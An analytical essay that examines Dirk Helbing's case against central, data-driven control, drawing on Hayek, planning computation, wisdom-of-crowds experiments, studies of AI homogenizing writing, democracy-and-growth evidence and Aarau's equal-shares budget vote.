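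It is hard to say what quantity would grow factorially. If the number of parts in a system doubles, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples. Gershenson's *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* offers a rough measure of complexity that combines the number of parts, the number of interactions and the complexity of each. By that measure, doubling the parts makes a system 64 times as complex if everything interacts with everything else, and 16 times if each part keeps the same number of links. Both increases are large, but neither is factorial. The number of possible orders of the parts does grow factorially, but a planner may not need to go through them all, as the example of the hundred names shows.

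Most large systems also consist of modules. If 100 two-state junctions fall into ten separate groups of ten, a computer has to check 10 times 1,024 settings, or 10,240, instead of about 10³⁰. Real districts affect one another, so the true figure is higher, but when the links between them are weak, the computer still has far fewer settings to check. Helbing similarly wrote in the plan for *FuturICT* that interactions often mean only a small fraction of variables matter.

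The number of links is also partly a matter of choice. Helbing proposed removing as many as possible when Gürtler (2018) interviewed him for *Decomplexing the system*. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Giancotti doubts that people ever had much control, and adds that whether the world has become more complex depends on how complexity is defined.

The figures for data and computing also need correcting. In *SMART DATA*, Helbing (2015) expected that within ten years connected devices would make data double every 12 hours. The volume would then grow a billion-billionfold every month, and no storage system could hold it. He also noted that the particle physics laboratory CERN keeps only the 0.1 per cent of its measurements that it needs to test a theory. A growing mass of unprocessed data therefore does not prove that a central controller lacks the data it needs.

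Computing for AI has grown much faster than Helbing assumed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even fourfold growth gives a factor of a million in ten years, compared with Helbing's 100 for processing power and 1,000 for data. Much of the increase came from buying more chips rather than faster ones, but governments can do that too. So in AI, at least, processing power has not fallen behind data in the way Helbing described. The combinatorial problem remains, because a computer that tries every combination of settings could handle only 20 more junctions with a million times the processing power.

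### Planning an economy

Economists argued about central planning long before supercomputers existed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel, for example, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to gather it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economize, though few of them know why it is scarce. Hayek thought a planner who had all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic.

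In a chapter of his book on the digital society, Helbing wrote that even with all the information and means at our disposal, we could not hope to compute the best state of the system. This objection would hold even with perfect data, whereas Hayek's concerns access to information and would hold even with an infinitely fast computer. In *SMART DATA*, Helbing also argues, much as Hayek did, that limited communication channels force a centre to ignore much of the local information that good solutions require.

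Hayek and Helbing also differ in their remedies. Hayek relied on prices, whereas Helbing wanted new institutions, such as reputation systems, to make self-regulation work. In *Economics 2.0*, Helbing (2013) stressed that markets often fail when people's actions affect others or when a few firms dominate.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell replied to the computational objection in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They pointed out that each product needs only a small number of others as direct inputs, so a planner can work out how much steel, power and labour a given list of final goods requires by repeated approximation, without searching through combinations. If an economy has ten million products with 100 direct inputs each, one pass through the table of inputs takes a billion multiplications. A few dozen passes usually give a good answer, which a laptop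 can compute in minutes. This is a strong reply to the claim that scale alone makes planning impossible, but the method only checks whether a plan is feasible and does not find the best one.

Finding the best plan takes much more computation. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Optimizes You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity when all the relationships are proportional, for example when twice the output needs twice the steel. Linear programming is not NP-hard, but the solving time still rises steeply with the number of variables. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a 12-million-variable problem in one second. At the growth rate he used, a problem a thousand times as large, with separate variables for places, dates and qualities, would take about a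 thousand years. His estimate assumes a general-purpose method, and a planner could save time by exploiting the structure of the economy or accepting a rougher answer. He also argued that real production is often not proportional, and that planners would have to get honest data from managers with reasons to lie.

Few historical cases clearly test whether a computer system can run an economy. In the early 1970s Chile linked state-run factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. According to the article published by Deutsche Telekom, the system helped the government cope with a general strike. But a military coup ended Salvador Allende's government in September 1973, and the experiment was too short to settle the question.

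AI has reopened Hayek's question of whether central control can work. Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, argued that central control was inefficient in the twentieth century because nobody could process all the information in one place, and that AI may reverse this. Machine learning improves with more data, so a state that pooled the medical records of a billion people might build better algorithms than one that protected privacy. This seriously challenges Helbing, who treats more data mainly as a growing burden on the centre. However, a state can pool data without centralizing decisions. A health service could train a model on everyone's records and leave treatment decisions to doctors and patients.

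In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local know-how into records that others can use and increase the amount of information a centre can process. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. How much they weaken it depends on how much of the foreman's knowledge a machine can capture before conditions change. The traffic lights suggest one limit, because information about which cars are coming is useful for less than a minute.

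On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which its AI had found. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts counts this among the two big open problems of the field. Linear programming had been considered tractable since 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan proved that a computer can solve it in polynomial time. But the guaranteed number of steps in his method and its polynomial successors depended partly on how many digits the numbers had, whereas the new guarantee depends only on the number of variables and constraints. This changes little for a planner, because Helbing already accepted central optimization for linear planning, as long as it needs no innovation. A strongly polynomial algorithm can also be slow on billions of variables, so Shalizi's worry about size remains.

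Linear programming can't handle yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a factory or which light to turn green, and problems with many such choices are in general still NP-hard. No algorithm can supply the foreman's knowledge, either, or determine which quantity planners should maximize.

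## Group judgment and public choice: diversity and disputed goals

Helbing thinks that even if a central authority had computed the best plan for a society, imposing it would do harm because the society would lose its diversity. In *Google as God?*, he compared social diversity to biodiversity and called for the same protection. He also complained that online recommendations for books, films and political opinions undermine the "wisdom of crowds", whereby a group's average guess can be accurate even when most of its members guess badly.

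### What diversity protects

The argument that diversity makes systems more resilient rests mostly on arithmetic. If ten hospitals use the same booking software, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, all ten will fail together about once a century. If each hospital uses different software with the same failure rate, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. But the chance that at least one fails rises from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Diversity spreads the failures out without changing their average number. This helps hospitals that can take each other's patients, but it makes things worse where a single failure does all the damage. Helbing also admits that diversity has a drawback, because different systems need common standards to work together.

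Helbing relies on the social scientist Scott Page for his argument about innovation. In 2004 Page and Lu Hong published a mathematical model in which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to get stuck at the same points. But this result depends largely on the assumption that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can go further.

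A central authority can also promote diversity. Governments keep seed banks, break up monopolies and pay rival teams to develop vaccines. Helbing's own comparison with endangered species supports this, since states protect those species largely by law. His objection applies to an authority that imposes a single optimum on everyone, not to all central direction.

### How a group's guess can beat its members

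Helbing's third benefit, better group judgment, has an exact formula behind it:

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose a jar holds 110 sweets and three people guess 60, 90 and 150. Their squared errors are 2,500, 400 and 1,600, which average 1,500. The average guess is 100, and the variance around it is 1,400. The group's squared error is therefore 1,500 − 1,400, or 100, which means the average guess is 10 sweets off.

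More variety does not always make a group more accurate, because the two terms on the right change together. If the third person had guessed 240, the variance would have risen to 6,200 and the average squared error to 6,600, so the group would have been 20 sweets off. If instead all three heard the original average and moved halfway towards it, to 80, 95 and 125, the variance would drop from 1,400 to 350 and the average squared error from 1,500 to 450. Both fall by 1,050, so the group would still be 10 sweets off.

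Helbing and three co-authors, including Lorenz and Rauhut, tested this with 144 people in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). Participants sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40 per cent of the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers.

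Seeing other answers narrowed the range of opinion and made participants more confident, but it did not significantly reduce the group's error. When the researchers ranked the 12 guesses, the truth lay about one place further from the middle than in groups whose members could not see each other's answers. An official who consulted such a group would have received less information from it, despite its greater agreement.

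The result is less damaging to social influence than the paper's title suggests. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have improved, and the psychologist Simon Farrell confirmed this when he reanalysed the data in 2011. The group's error even fell slightly, especially where participants saw the average. This happened because most people guessed too low, while a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far above the truth, to 838 murders when the real number was 198. Seeing that inflated figure moved people in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group by its geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge values and came to 174. The choice of average greatly affected how accurate the crowd looked. Over all the questions, the geometric mean beat an individual's first guess 77 per cent of the time, and the ordinary average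 only 21 per cent.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that a group's accuracy also depends on who sees whose guesses. They put 1,040 people into 26 online networks of 40, and had another 320 answer the same questions without contact. In half the networks, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average guess. After two revisions, the spread of guesses had shrunk by 43 per cent, but the error of the group's average had fallen by 10 per cent. People whose first guesses were accurate changed them less, and so drew the others towards the truth. In the other half, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest. These groups improved when that person's guess pulled them towards the truth and got worse when it pulled them away. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, Becker found that contact made individuals more accurate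 but barely changed the group's average.

This fits Helbing's distrust of a single powerful centre, but it does not hold everywhere. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups with a few very high guesses did better when influence was more centralized. Suppose the truth is 120, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. The plain average is 1,090. If one randomly chosen person gets a third of the weight and all ten share the rest equally, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the chosen person guessed 100, which lowers the group's answer to 760. The median would have given 100 without any leader, so the example also supports using a better way to combine guesses. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modelling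 paper, had already concluded that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially.

None of these experiments gave the central person better information than the others, whereas a government usually has some. They show the danger of following one person whose judgment nobody checks, but they don't test what a well-informed central authority could add.

### When everyone asks the same machine

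A recommendation system or chatbot can influence far more people than the central person in a network of 40 can. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI model, and some wrote their own metaphor and let the AI polish only the explanation. They then measured how similar in meaning each metaphor was to the others in its pool.

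AI ideas made the pools of metaphors less varied, while AI polishing left their variety about the same. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more diverse pool than native speakers. With AI ideas, there was no detectable difference between the two groups, but the test of whether the difference had changed was inconclusive. Independent raters generally gave higher marks to metaphors written with AI ideas. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept the AI's suggestions, which reduced the variety of the shared pool. In Helbing's terms, this loss is an externality, and it would be hard to measure with his sensors.

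Dong and Yakura also had three AI models write as the participants, using the participants' real backgrounds. Even the most varied model produced only 75 per cent of the diversity of the people who wrote unaided. On this evidence, a planner who consulted simulated citizens instead of real ones would hear too narrow a range of ideas, at least until better models close the gap.

Other studies mostly agree, but they measure different things. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It also notes that most such research compares purely human text with purely machine text, whereas students usually mix the two. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes a study of 880,000 texts in which AI made writing simpler and more uniform but did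 not change its core content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI also influenced the views people expressed. This is much closer to Helbing's concern than a loss of style.

Nobody has yet shown that a society whose members write alike invents less or recovers more slowly from a crisis. But the studies reveal a gap in Helbing's argument, because no authority ordered these writers to use AI. Diversity can shrink when millions of people freely choose the same few assistants, so decentralized choice alone is not enough to protect it.

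### Nobody knows the right goal

A group can average its guesses about the number of murders, but averaging cannot resolve a disagreement about what a society should want. The goals Helbing lists in the Edge essay, from national product to happiness, can conflict. He adds elsewhere that people often discover too late that they chose wrongly, as he suspects the organisers of the 2015 Hajj did.

A vote does not always settle which goal a society should pursue. Suppose a third of voters rank income first, sustainability second and leisure third. Another third prefer sustainability, then leisure, then income, and the last third prefer leisure, then income, then sustainability. Two thirds then prefer income to sustainability, two thirds prefer sustainability to leisure, and two thirds prefer leisure to income. Whichever goal the ruler picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet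 described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and it is as much a problem for Helbing's participatory society as for his dictator.

Helbing concludes that adaptation and resilience should replace optimization. But adaptation and resilience also have to be judged by some standard. A mining region that loses its mines can adapt by retraining the miners or by losing its population, and somebody has to judge which of these counts as success. A more modest conclusion seems safer. Since any goal may turn out to be wrong, a society should be able to change its goals without a revolution, which is possible through elections but not under a permanent wise king.

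### Does democracy pay?

Helbing also argues that democracy makes countries richer. This is an odd argument for him to make, because he doubts that income is the right goal, but it would at least be a reply to an autocrat who believes it is.

Helbing's evidence is thin. The finding by Nax and Schorr that he quotes covers only the most developed democracies. In his chapter of Leopoldina's *Crossing Boundaries in Science* (2017), he says that Hungary fell from first to last in eastern Europe, but he doesn't name the ranking. Hungary's income per head stayed above Bulgaria's and rose from about two thirds of the EU average in 2010 to about three quarters in 2023. Turkey's economy grew by more than 7 per cent in 2017, the year the chapter appeared, and ran into a currency crisis a year later. The chart of "saturated" world trade comes from a 2012 web page. Trade has grown since then, and nobody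 was optimizing it.

Economists have much stronger evidence. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. After allowing for the fact that dictatorships often fall after a slump, they estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent over 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. In 2020, Marco Colagrossi and colleagues pooled about 2,000 published estimates and also found a positive effect, though it was weaker than that of education and skills. Official statistics may understate democracy's advantage. In 2022, Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

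The most relevant study for Hungary and Turkey is *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023) by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch. They estimated that 15 years after a populist takes office, income per head is about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Helbing was probably right about the general direction, even though his examples do not establish it. But these findings are averages, and China is a very large exception. Like Nax and Schorr's work, the studies also compare political regimes rather than ways of using data.

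### Sensors, credits and assistants

Helbing's plan to price externalities depends on measuring them. In 2016 his team was working on Nervousnet, a platform that would do this with smartphones and other connected sensors. People could earn money by sharing their data, and Helbing also wanted to reward cooperation and education.

Helbing wants several kinds of credit instead of money alone. He compares the economy to the human body, which needs water, protein, vitamins and minerals, and cannot replace one with more of another. Digital assistants would help people see the side effects of a deal and decide what to do. If a workshop earns 100 francs a day and its noise costs the neighbours 60, the workshop can pay them 80 and everyone gains. If the noise costs them 140, the assistants should advise against the deal and protect the neighbours.

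A sensor can measure the noise in decibels but not whether the harm is worth 60 francs or 140, because that depends on whether a neighbour works nights or has a sick child. Hayek thought no planner could collect this kind of local knowledge. If people can freely trade the several kinds of credit, exchange rates will turn them back into something like one currency. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much recycling credit a person needs, and for what.

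Incentives can also backfire. Alan Kirman, who spoke just before Helbing at the Leopoldina, gave the example of day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, because the fine had turned a moral duty into a price they were willing to pay. Kirman expects people to adapt to whatever rules a government sets, in ways nobody can predict well. Helbing himself makes this argument about complex systems, and it applies to designers of incentives as well as to dictators.

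Nervousnet never grew large enough to test these ideas. Helbing's group released open-source software and a phone app, but the project remained research rather than the public infrastructure he had described. Some of the group later worked on Finance 4.0, which produced a demonstration system where communities could create their own tokens to reward actions they valued. No city or country has based its economy on several kinds of credit.

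Helbing also proposes large online platforms for public deliberation. But in reporting their experiment, Lorenz, Helbing and their colleagues wrote that a loss of diversity "appears to be a necessary byproduct of transparent decision-making processes". A platform could reduce the problem by asking people to record their views before they see anyone else's. The metaphor experiment supports the same order for digital assistants, since people's ideas stayed varied when they thought first and asked the AI afterwards.

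### A budget vote in Aarau

One part of this programme was tested in a real vote in 2023, when the Swiss city of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 proposals, and the city picked the winners using the "method of equal shares". This rule divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can cover the cost from their shares.

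Suppose 100 voters have 10,000 francs to spend. Sixty of them want two projects in the centre that cost 5,000 francs each, and forty want four projects in a suburb that cost 1,000 francs each. If the money goes to the projects with the most votes until it runs out, the centre gets all of it. Under equal shares, each voter controls 100 francs, so the forty can pay for all four of their projects and the sixty can pay for one of theirs.

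In Aarau, 17 projects won, whereas the usual count would have funded seven. Evangelos Pournaras, Helbing and colleagues reported in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) that the winners represented more parts of the city and a wider range of preferences, and that citizens preferred proportional rules of this kind. Equal shares can reject an expensive project that most people want, as it does in the example, so funding more projects is not automatically better. But Aarau dealt with disputed goals without anyone having to define a single goal function.

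The method suits a budget that a city can divide, but a country cannot give each group its own carbon tax or foreign policy. The city also fixed the sum and the voting rule beforehand, so residents chose freely within those limits.

### Who sets the rules, and who watches?

Helbing assured Kirman at the Leopoldina that he did not want governments to tell people how to act, but said he had nothing against them as "coordinating and enabling institutions". He also said that complexity science should identify the institutions that produce desirable outcomes. That gives the people who define "desirable" a lot of power, even if they never issue an order. Kirman had pointed out that governments do a lot of innovation, which counts against Helbing's view that innovation happens mostly at the bottom.

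Helbing proposed that the public manage such platforms the way it manages Wikipedia. This is reasonable for a shared source of information, but a platform that decided what people pay for making noise would attract much more determined lobbying than Wikipedia does.

Helbing discussed personal data more fully in a 2019 interview with the executive-search firm Egon Zehnder, *The time has come to reinvent democracy and capitalism*. He proposed giving everyone the key to a personal "data safe" so that they could decide who may use its contents, for what purpose, for how long and perhaps at what price. AI assistants would learn which companies deserve trust, and a company that misused data would soon lose access to most of its customers.

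This would work fairly well for shopping or music, where the customer wants the service. It would work badly for externalities, because people who cause harm have an incentive to withhold their data. If sharing is voluntary, the noisiest people will opt out and the prices will be wrong. If it is compulsory, the platform will hold a record of each person's good and bad conduct, much like the citizen score that Helbing condemns, but with several numbers instead of one.

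Helbing could avoid part of this dilemma by measuring places and firms instead of people. A sensor on a lamp post can record how loud a street is without identifying anyone, and many governments already require factories to report their emissions. But such a sensor can't show who made the noise, so rewarding or charging individuals for their behaviour would still require monitoring them.
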